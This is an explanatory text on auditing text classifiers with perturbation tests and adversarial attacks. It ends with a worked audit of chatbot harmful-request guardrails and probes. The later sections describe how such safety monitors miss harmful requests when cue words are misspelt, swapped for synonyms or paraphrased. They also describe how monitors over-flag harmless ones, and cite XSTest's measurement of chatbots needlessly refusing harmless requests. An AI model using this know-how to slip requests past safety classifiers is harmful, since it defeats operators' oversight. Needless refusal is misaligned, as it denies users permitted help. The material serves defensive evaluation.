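Block sensitivity is a better guide to how much a classifier's output should change when words are replaced than when they are shuffled, because it doesn't measure the need for word order. The most sensitive rule in the example doesn't depend on order at all, since shuffling three cues never changes whether their number is odd. A rule that uses only the first word has a sensitivity of just 1 but depends entirely on order. In published results, MRPC has much higher block sensitivity than SST-2, yet Pham and colleagues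 gave both a word-order sensitivity score of 0.32.

It also takes a lot of computation, since an 11-word text has 2,048 possible groups of words. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by replacing single words and counting how often a given classifier changes its label. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing which option to try next when each trial gives only a little information. Here the options are words, and the program runs more trials on those that seem likely to flip labels.

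On about 35,000 airline tweets from CheckList, place names and people's names mostly scored low, such as 0.04 for "Newark", while "exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76. One username scored 0.93, which looks like a fault in the classifier, because a username shouldn't determine whether a tweet is favourable.

Pandey and colleagues thus measure how a particular classifier behaves, whereas Hahn and colleagues try to measure the task. Testing words one at a time also misses redundant evidence, as the "any cue" rule with three cues shows. SMAB helps find suspicious words, but a low score for a word doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it.

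### Pairs with the same words and different labels

Pairs of natural sentences that share their words but need different labels test more directly whether a classifier uses word order. Most of the off-distribution objection doesn't apply to them, because both sentences are ordinary English. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides 108,463 pairs with high word overlap for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

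Zhang and colleagues' program swapped words or phrases of the same grammatical type and used a language model to reject unnatural results. Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable candidate, which suggests that few sentences can be rearranged this way. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Most swaps changed the meaning, so for the Wikipedia set the researchers added sentences reworded by translating text into German and back, to supply enough pairs that matched in meaning.

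They first trained classifiers on ordinary question pairs from Quora, then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. The classifiers are now of historical interest, but the before-and-after design remains useful. These are the accuracies on Quora-based pairs:

| Classifier | Ordinary pairs | PAWS pairs, before PAWS training | PAWS pairs, after PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
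| BiLSTM, which reads in both directions | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DecAtt, which matches words but ignores order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN, which compares short phrases | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs have the same meaning, so a classifier that always answered "same" would score about 31%. Before the extra training, every classifier scored close to that. Their training data had encouraged this answer, since only 20% of roughly 1,000 ordinary Quora pairs with identical words differed in meaning.

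Always answering "different" would score about 69%, so DecAtt's rise to 67.4% may largely reflect a switch towards that answer. BERT and DIIN clearly learned more, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 90.5%. On the Wikipedia pairs, always answering "different" would score about 56%. After training, the word-counting classifier reached 55.8% on these pairs and BERT reached 90.4%.

The same BERT design could learn to use word order when the training examples required it, so its initial failure came from its training data. A tester auditing a finished classifier needs the score from before any extra training. The score after that training shows whether new data could fix the problem or a different design is needed.

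A tester who writes pairs like the toy review and its favourable reordering should count a pair as correct only if the classifier, reading one text at a time, labels both texts correctly. A bag-of-words model gives both texts the same label, so it gets half of the texts right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right.

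## How these tests differ from adversarial attacks

Perturbation tests and adversarial attacks can measure different things even when they edit a text in the same way, because only attacks use the classifier's responses to select edits.

Let pᵢ be the probability that one random edit flips the label of text i. The two methods estimate different quantities:

- average failure = the mean of pᵢ over all texts, which is the expected flip rate
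- worst-case failure = the share of texts for which at least one allowed edit flips the label

| | Perturbation test | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn what the classifier relies on, or how it copes with ordinary noise | Learn whether a deliberate search can make it fail |
| Choice of edit | A rule fixed in advance | A search that depends on the classifier's responses |
| Access to the model | A few predictions per text | Often hundreds of predictions per text, sometimes the weights too |
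| Limits on meaning | None for destructive edits | Every successful edit must leave the correct label unchanged |
| Quantity reported | Mean absolute change, flip rate | Accuracy under attack, attack success rate, number of queries |

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) uses the attack measures in the last row to compare defences. Attack success rates normally cover only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, so they aren't directly comparable with a flip rate over all texts.

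### One heavy word and nine light ones

Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, and a ten-word text contains one word of weight 3.0 and nine of weight 0.2. The text scores 3.0 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8. Deleting a random word lowers the score on average by

1/10 × 3.0 + 9/10 × 0.2 = 0.48

Deleting the heaviest word lowers the score by 3.0, more than six times the average drop from a random deletion. If the threshold is 2, deleting that word leaves 1.8 and flips the label, while deleting any other word leaves 4.6. A random deletion therefore flips this text's label 10% of the time, while an attacker who can choose the word flips it every time.

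If all ten words instead have a weight of 0.48, the text still scores 4.8, and deleting a random word still lowers the score by 0.48 on average. But now every deletion lowers it by exactly 0.48, and it takes six deletions to get below the threshold. The average alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, found a similar gap in a real classifier. They trained a support vector machine on weighted word counts to sort complaints about financial companies into four product categories. Replacing a random 20% of the words lowered its accuracy from 88% to 86%, while choosing the words by the model's own weights lowered it to 65%. About 61% of the test complaints belonged to one category, so the attacked classifier did little better than always choosing that category. The replacements were neighbours in an embedding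 and were not checked further for meaning, so some of the changed predictions may have been reasonable.

The search lowered accuracy much less without access to the model's internals. When it estimated the important words with LIME, which needs just the classifier's outputs, accuracy fell only to 82%.

### From repeated draws to a search

Anyone who keeps trying random edits until one works is already carrying out a simple search. If the draws are independent, the probability that all k of them leave text i's label alone is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected share of texts that flip at least once is therefore

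(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The result depends on how the flips are spread over the texts. In each of these three cases the average flip rate is 5%:

| Draws per text | Every text flips 5% of the time | A fifth of the texts flip 25% of the time | 5% of the texts always flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% | 5% |

The outer columns show the two extremes. With an average flip rate of 5%, the expected share of texts that flip at least once in 20 draws can range from 5% to 64%.

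As k grows, the share approaches the proportion of texts with at least one harmful edit. If, for each text, exactly one in 10,000 possible edits flips the prediction, the average flip rate is 0.01% but the worst-case failure rate is 100%. A low average flip rate therefore doesn't rule out a high worst-case failure rate. The average does set a lower limit on worst-case failure, because an expected flip rate of 5% requires at least 5% of the texts to have a harmful edit.

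The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse if we count the texts that flip at least once instead of averaging the flip rate over draws. Suppose classifier A flips on 5% of draws for every text, and classifier B always flips on 10% of the texts and never on the rest. B has twice the average flip rate, but after 20 draws A has flipped at least once on 64% of the texts and B on 10%.

Two draws per text are enough to start distinguishing whether all texts flip occasionally or a few always flip. If every text flips 5% of the time, both draws flip on only 0.25% of texts, but if 5% of the texts always flip, both draws flip on 5%. Ganesh and colleagues used one draw per text in their typo test, so their results can't show which pattern applies.

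*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both quantities for a model that answers questions about images. Shifting an image sideways or vertically changed 6.2% of answers on average, but 16.8% of images had at least one shift that changed the answer. Across all the edits, the figures were 7.9% and 37.6%. The 37.6% includes edits that wrote a caption naming a different answer onto the image, which is closer to an attack than to ordinary noise.

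For text, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, compared random choices with deliberate searches. They replaced words in film-review sentences with neighbours in an embedding and counted how often a BERT classifier's answer became wrong:

| Method | Success with strict limits on meaning | Success with no such limits |
|---|---|---|
| One random pass through the words | 11.5% | 68.3% |
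| Continued random sampling | 17.3% | 98.7% |
| Greedy search, taking the best edit at each step | 20.6% | 100% |

Random sampling achieved most of the search's success rate. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because both random methods kept any replacement that moved the score in the attacker's favour, so later draws built on earlier ones. Continued sampling could also change the same word more than once, which the other methods couldn't do.

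Without limits on changes in meaning, continued sampling needed 16 queries per text on average, compared with 1,112 for the greedy search. But sampling changed 37.5% of the words, while the search changed 9.2%. Under the strict limits, the search had little to choose from because the average word in the embedding had fewer than one permitted neighbour.

Failing to find a harmful edit doesn't prove that none exists. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that high accuracy under attack may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that models can look more robust than they are when the search is short. Their search tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. An attack that doesn't try every allowed edit gives only a lower limit on worst-case failure, so its report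 should state how many queries it made.

### Random and worst-case noise in theory

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much larger random noise has to be than worst-case noise to change a label. They treat an input as a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each number in the input, and the classifier as a boundary dividing that space. The worst-case noise is the shortest step from that point across the boundary, and its length is r.

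A linear classifier with two labels has a flat boundary, so only the part of a step that points straight towards the boundary brings an input closer to it. A random step spreads its length over all d dimensions, so typically only about 1/√d of that length points towards the boundary. If the boundary is a distance r away, random noise must have a length of about √d × r to reach it. For the photographs in one experiment, √d was about 400. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even when the boundary is very close.

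They also analysed a mixture, which they call semi-random noise. They pick m directions at random, then search for the shortest harmful step that combines only those directions. This step has a length of about √(d/m) × r. If m is 1% of d, the length is about 10r, so for those photographs, searching a hundredth of the dimensions would reduce the factor from 400 to 10.

For classifiers with curved boundaries, the same relation holds approximately if the boundary is flat enough near the input. Fawzi and colleagues checked it on four image classifiers. When m was between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the average length needed was at most 10% above the prediction.

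This theory does not fit text well, because a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. In the example with ten equal weights, the worst single deletion is no worse than the average one. The theory gives a ratio of √10, or about 3.2, because it allows small changes to all ten inputs at once in the most harmful combination. Putting the number of words into the formula would therefore be a mistake. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, which changes only some of the numbers and so more closely resembles editing a few words, but its experiments also used image classifiers.

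The theory explains why good results under random edits are weak evidence of how a classifier will perform under attack, and why even a limited search for harmful edits can do much more damage than choosing edits at random.

### TextFooler and the limits on meaning

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an influential early attack on BERT. It is designed to find the words that matter most to a prediction and replace them with near-synonyms until the label changes. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film-review sentences, with an average of 166 queries per text, and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics, with an average of 357.

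TextFooler automatically checked that each edited text stayed similar to the original, but the check was too lenient. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). In half of the edited texts, a grammar checker also found more errors than in the original. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which seems correct because the edits changed the review's meaning.

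Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, and rejected edits that added grammatical errors. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. When they dropped only the limit on how similar a replacement word must be, the rate rose to 53–87%.

Much of TextFooler's success therefore came from edits it should not have allowed. The low success rates under strict limits don't prove that BERT was robust, though, since those limits probably also excluded some good synonyms, and the attack involved no other kind of rewording. A later, larger study of human readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), also found that word-based attacks change how people understand a text.

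Synonyms that change a text's meaning are a bigger problem for an attack than for a perturbation test. Suppose 5% of candidate replacements change the meaning. A test that picks at random gets one of these 5% of the time. An attack that searches 50 independent candidates encounters at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and it tends to select them because a change in meaning is especially likely to flip the label. Having people check a random sample of edits gives reasonable evidence for a perturbation test, but for an attack they need to check the successful edits.

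### A measure between the average and the worst case

In *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) defined a measure that searches over one choice and averages over the others. They noticed that many successful attacks changed only one word, and often used the same replacement word in many texts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

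Their first quantity, κ, describes a replacement word w. Take all the texts that the classifier labels correctly, and put w in place of each word of a text in turn:

κ(w) = the share of texts for which w flips the label in at least one position

The second, ρ, describes the classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a replacement word for which no position flips the label, so

ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the whole vocabulary

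The measure takes the worst position for each word but averages over words and texts, so ρ can be high even when an attack is very successful. Suppose there are ten texts and ten replacement words, and each word flips only one text, a different one each time. Every word then has a κ of 10% and ρ is 90%, but an attacker who tries all ten words succeeds on every text.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. They computed both quantities exactly by trying every word in every position, which took 197 hours of computing on a graphics processor for news topics and 115 for film reviews:

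| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Texts flipped by a word of average κ | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Texts flipped by the top 0.1% of words, up to | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Success of an attack using 50 high-κ words | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The attack had to keep each edited text similar to the original by an automatic measure, and human readers judged that 87% of its news examples and 93% of its review examples kept their correct label. If those shares hold for all the successes, the success rates counting only texts that kept their correct label are about 72% for news and 87% for reviews, still several times the rate for the average word.

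κ and ρ themselves ignore meaning and fluency. Replacing "wonderful" with "awful" in a short review should change a good classifier's answer, but ρ counts the change against the classifier. On short reviews, a perfect reader would score below 100%.

This complicates the results of a defence that Xu and colleagues tested. They retrained BERT on texts with one word replaced, often the word most likely to cause an error, and kept the original labels:

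| | ρ on training texts | ρ on test texts | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, before | 91.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 93.7% |
| News, after | 97.4% | 94.1% | 33.7% | 94.3% |
| Reviews, before | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% | 87.7% |
| Reviews, after | 99.8% | 83.1% | 61.8% | 87.5% |

(The values of ρ here come from a faster method that misses some flips, so they are slightly too high.)

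The defence clearly made the attack less successful. But a ρ of 99.8% on the training reviews is suspicious, because almost no single-word replacement in any position changes the label. The retrained classifier may have learned to keep its answer even when a replacement reverses the opinion, or it may have memorised those reviews. The much lower 83.1% on test reviews fits the second explanation, and is a good reason to measure ρ on texts the classifier hasn't seen.

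Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed another compromise, which requires a classifier to withstand most edits instead of all. They tested it on images, but a perturbation test on text can use the same idea by reporting the share of texts with pᵢ below a limit such as 1%. This takes many draws per text. If a text shows no flip in 300 independent draws, the tester can be about 95% confident that pᵢ is below 1%, since a text with a pᵢ of exactly 1% would pass only 4.9% of the time. The result still doesn't rule out a rare harmful edit that an attacker could find.

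### When to use which

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that the reason for an evaluation should determine its method. Hardly anyone gains when a classifier misroutes a customer's question, so its operator mainly needs to know how often ordinary typos and rewordings cause errors. A perturbation test with realistic edits measures this. An attack would find some misspelling that sends a question to the wrong department, but wouldn't show how often customers type it.

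A perturbation test also shows better than an attack what a classifier relies on. In the toy example, one shuffle in eight flips the negation classifier's label for "The film was not good, it was bad". An attack that searched through the shuffles would succeed on this review, just as it would if seven in eight flipped the label. Only the average over all shuffles distinguishes a classifier that depends on one pair of words from one that reacts to almost any change in order.

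Spammers can keep rewording a blocked message until it gets through, even without technical skill, so the average flip rate for a single edit understates the risk to a spam filter. To measure that risk, the filter's operator needs to run an adversarial attack with at least as many queries and as much access as a real spammer could have, and have people check that the messages that get through are still spam.

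The operator of a spam filter needs a perturbation test as well as an adversarial attack, because legitimate senders also make typos, and a filter that withstands every attack by blocking anything unusual would block their messages. The two tests should use separate texts. The attack starts from spam that the filter catches, while the perturbation test includes legitimate messages that it lets through.

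If an attack succeeds mostly by changing one word, a perturbation test can show whether the weakness is general. The tester makes the same replacement in a random sample of texts. As a control, the tester also puts other words of similar frequency in the same positions, then compares how often the predicted label changes in each case. A large difference points to a lexical cue that also affects ordinary messages, while a small one suggests that the attack depended on finding unusual texts.

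## A worked audit of a classifier that detects harmful requests

Many chatbot operators run a classifier that flags harmful requests before the chatbot answers them. A classifier that relies on surface words flags harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. It also misses harmful requests without such a word, such as "How can I read my neighbour's email without her noticing?"

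Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because the request about Python scores higher than the one about email. Any threshold low enough to catch the email request also flags the Python request.

### Probes on unfamiliar requests

Some of these classifiers are probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Probes take little compute, and their builders hope that hidden states capture what a request means. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *False Sense of Security*, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

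They took the hidden state of each request's last token in the model's last layer. They then trained a support vector machine to separate harmless instructions in a collection called Alpaca from harmful requests in one of two other collections. On new requests from the same collections, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. On other collections the probes did far worse. The ranges cover the seven models:

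| Harmful training collection | Accuracy on familiar requests | Harmful requests caught, HarmBench | Harmful requests caught, AdvBench | Harmless requests flagged, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for four of the seven models flagged harmless Dolly requests more often than harmful AdvBench ones. Grammar may be the reason. Alpaca consists of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", so a probe could separate it from the questions in ForbiddenQuestions without learning anything about harm. It would then flag harmless questions such as Dolly's "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" and pass AdvBench's harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

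Other evidence makes it plausible that probes learn where a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. A separate classifier, given a model's internal features, identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, one model's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. (AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) That loss looks milder than the one Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because the training data was more varied. But AUC doesn't measure whether scores fall on the right side of the threshold.

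Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, using only counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, reached 94.2% to 97.9%. These results show that the familiar test was easy, but the last-layer probes could still rely on something other than word counts, since two classifiers can agree on easy texts for different reasons, as the toy classifiers did.

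The language models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was malicious, the models identified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench as malicious. The probes had evidently missed information that the models could use.

### Harmless content in a harmful frame

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence frame. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for three models had recognised 98.6% to 100% of the original requests, but were 8.0% to 37.0% accurate on the swapped versions.

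The swapped requests are harmless, so an accuracy of 8% to 37% means the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. A probe that relied on "bomb" would have stopped flagging the request once the word was gone. The result therefore suggests that the probes rely more on the sentence frame than on trigger words.

The paper is inconsistent about which label is correct for the swapped requests. According to one passage, a good classifier should do worse on them, which makes sense only if "harmful" still counts as the correct answer. But according to the discussion of the next experiment, the probes mistook harmless content for harmful, and a plot shows the hidden states of swapped and original requests close together. Both fit the reading that the probes kept flagging harmless text.

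In the next experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the swapped requests from two collections. Accuracy rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended heavily on instructional phrasing.

The paraphrases may have changed more than the phrasing, though. In the swap, replacements were supposed to look or sound like the original words, and the instructions gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A text with such a replacement is odd English and still contains most of a suspicious word. A paraphrase could fix the English and remove the suspicious word while also changing the frame.

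Wang and colleagues also don't report what happened to paraphrases of the harmful originals. The probes rely mainly on the frame if they missed those paraphrases, and also on the content if they caught them. The study didn't include word shuffling, deletion, typos or synonym substitution, so it can't show whether the probes use word order or how much a single trigger word contributes.

### XSTest and alarming words

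The evidence for trigger words comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts built to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts in ten types, including figures of speech, definitions and questions about video games. It also has 200 harmful prompts made by slightly editing the harmless ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The researchers attribute needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

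The probes that Wang and colleagues trained flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. Trigger words are a likely cause, but the sentence frame may account for some of the false alarms, since every XSTest prompt is a question. A matched control would involve replacing only the alarming word, as in "How do I stop a Python process?", and counting how many flags disappear. The audit also needs the share of harmful XSTest prompts that the probes catch, because a probe that flags everything would catch them all.

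Probes can do better when the training data requires it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on prompt types held out from training. Their AUC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, another collection of harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones, the probes' lead in AUC shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. These probes therefore use more than the words, but how much more depends heavily on the test set.

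A contrasting case comes from Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their classifier, LEG, labels a request and also marks the words that explain the label. They compared it with a plain classifier built on the same language model. These are the XSTest results for the larger versions:

| Training collection | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, LEG | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, LEG |
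|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 84 (33.6%) | 55 (22.0%) | 28 (14.0%) | 37 (18.5%) |
| WildGuardMix | 16 (6.4%) | 4 (1.6%) | 30 (15.0%) | 23 (11.5%) |
| ToxicChat | 31 (12.4%) | 28 (11.2%) | 78 (39.0%) | 57 (28.5%) |

Islam and Surdeanu report false-alarm rates and F1 scores, which are enough to calculate how many harmful prompts a classifier misses. If a classifier catches c of the 200 harmful prompts and flags f harmless ones, F1 = 2c/(c + f + 200). LEG trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 0.9291 and flags 4 harmless prompts, so it catches 177 harmful prompts and misses 23.

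Changing the training data reduced false alarms more than adding explanations did. Training the plain classifier on WildGuardMix instead of AEGIS2.0 removed 68 false alarms, while adding explanations removed between 3 and 29. With AEGIS2.0, LEG also missed nine more harmful prompts than the plain classifier, so some of its reduction in false alarms there may only come from flagging fewer prompts overall. The smaller LEG trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 100 harmless prompts, three more than its plain counterpart.

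Two newer guardrails trained on WildGuardMix also have low false-alarm rates on XSTest, so rates of 40% to 80% are avoidable. Arbiter, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), has a rate of 4.8%. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), has a rate of 4.0% and, by the same calculation, misses only nine harmful prompts.

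### Texts and threshold

An audit needs harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that contain alarming words. These should come from sources that did not supply the training data. Each source should preferably contain both harmful and harmless requests, so that the source doesn't reveal the label.

The audit should start by checking the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces some of its classifier's false alarms to words such as "charge" and "punish" in innocent contexts, but finds that other texts counted as false alarms had debatable labels and arguably deserved to be flagged.

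The audit should use the operator's threshold. A threshold chosen on convenient test data can lead to a badly wrong estimate of how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

Results for harmful and harmless texts belong in separate columns, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and editing the text reduces the number the classifier catches from 92 to 55. Misses rise from 8 to 45, but overall accuracy falls by less than 0.04 percentage points.

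### The tests in order

The audit starts with a bag-of-words baseline, trained on the same texts as the classifier if they are available. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on words and word pairs reaches an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier understands requests.

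The baseline and the classifier need thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate, or the one that flags more will look better at catching harm. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison on requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were. Linear probes caught 31.5% of the harmful requests and a classifier based on word counts caught 23.9%, although both had been nearly perfect on familiar data. The audit should also include a baseline for text length. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in the material a chatbot reads, and found that text lengths and position in the conversation alone gave an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

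Shuffling comes second because it needs no list of words. The tester shuffles whole words within each sentence, five times per text. Shuffling across a long prompt would also change where the harmful words appear, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows that several guardrails detect a harmful passage less well when it comes early in a long text.

The third test deletes the top cue words and, as a control, the same number of other content words. A simple cue score, adapted from one that Islam and Surdeanu use in training, is

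(h − s)/(h + s)

where h and s are the word's counts in equally large sets of harmful and harmless training texts. A word that occurs 90 times in the harmful set and 10 times in the harmless set scores 0.8. A word that occurs only once, in a harmful text, scores 1, so the tester should require a minimum count, say 20. Choosing cues from training texts also keeps the test from turning into a search for whichever deletion fools the classifier.

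Two published results show why this test needs care. Masking the three words that LEG rated most unsafe lowered its F1 on AEGIS2.0 from 87.8 to 37.8. But Islam and Surdeanu did not mask random words for comparison, and a request may no longer be harmful without those three words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing predictive words lowers the AUC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no evidence left should have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that harmful requests now mostly scored lower than harmless ones, so the deletion must have done more than erase evidence. Reviewers should therefore read the shortened requests, and the test should count misses only among those that are still harmful.

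Typos and then synonyms go into the same cue words, with the same edits to other words as controls.

The last test swaps the content and completes the comparison that Wang and colleagues left unfinished. It uses four versions of each harmful request, combining harmful or harmless content with the original frame or a paraphrase of it. The harmful paraphrase should keep the cue words so that only the frame changes. The harmless replacements should be ordinary words that make natural sentences, not words chosen to resemble the originals.

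### A results table with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented. They show the share of texts that an imaginary classifier flags at its operating threshold. Reviewers have confirmed that the harmful requests stay harmful after the deletions, typos, synonyms and paraphrase.

| Version of the texts (invented results) | 200 harmful requests | 500 ordinary harmless requests | 200 harmless requests with alarming words |
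|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 3% | 44% |
| Original, run again | 92% | 3% | 44% |
| Original, bag-of-words baseline | 87% | 3% | 51% |
| Words shuffled | 89% | 4% | 46% |
| Up to two top cue words deleted | 38% | 3% | 9% |
| As many other words deleted | 88% | 3% | 42% |
| Typos in the cue words | 55% | 3% | 19% |
| Typos in other words | 90% | 3% | 43% |
| Synonyms for the cue words | 61% | 3% | 22% |
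| Synonyms for other words | 90% | 3% | 44% |
| Paraphrased, cue words kept | 90% | – | – |
| Content swapped, same frame (now harmless) | 11% | – | – |
| Content swapped and paraphrased (now harmless) | 7% | – | – |

Deleting cue words lowers the classifier's detection rate on harmful requests by 54 percentage points, while deleting other words lowers it by 4. With 200 requests, the 95% interval around this 50-point difference is roughly ±7 points. Both deletions damage the sentences to a similar degree, so strange input alone can't explain the difference.

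Deleting the cue words loses 54 points. Misspelling them instead preserves 55 − 38 = 17 of those points, or 31%, and replacing them with synonyms preserves 61 − 38 = 23, or 43%. The classifier has learned something about related words, but it still depends strongly on the exact ones.

A small change under shuffling and a large one under deletion usually indicate that a classifier relies on lexical cues, though the same pattern appears if the task rarely needs word order. The last column helps to rule out that second explanation. It covers requests in which the context makes an alarming word harmless, and the classifier still flags 44% of them. Deleting the cue words reduces this to 9%, while deleting other words reduces it only to 42%.

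The tester could write this conclusion:

At its operating threshold, the classifier relies mainly on particular words. It catches 92% of the harmful requests as written, but only 55% when the main cue words are misspelt and 61% when synonyms replace them. It also flags 44% of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, and the same cue words cause most of these false alarms. Word order and sentence frame have little effect on how it classifies these texts. The results are averages over fixed edits, so they don't establish that the classifier would withstand someone who keeps rewording a request until it passes.

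The imaginary classifier flags only 11% of the requests with swapped content, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 63% to 92%. To correct these faults, a classifier that relies on the sentence frame needs training on harmless requests in the frames that harmful ones use, while one that relies on words needs training on harmless requests with the same words as harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes the second approach. For instance, it pairs harmful requests about arson with harmless ones about fire investigation that share terms such as "accelerant".

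When Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes to their probes' training data, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16% in applications seen during training. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the chatbot, up from 91%.

The repeat audit should include kinds of harmless requests that were missing from the new training data. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on data that included many harmless requests with alarming words, and the probes handled new requests of that kind well. But at a threshold suited to those requests, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.
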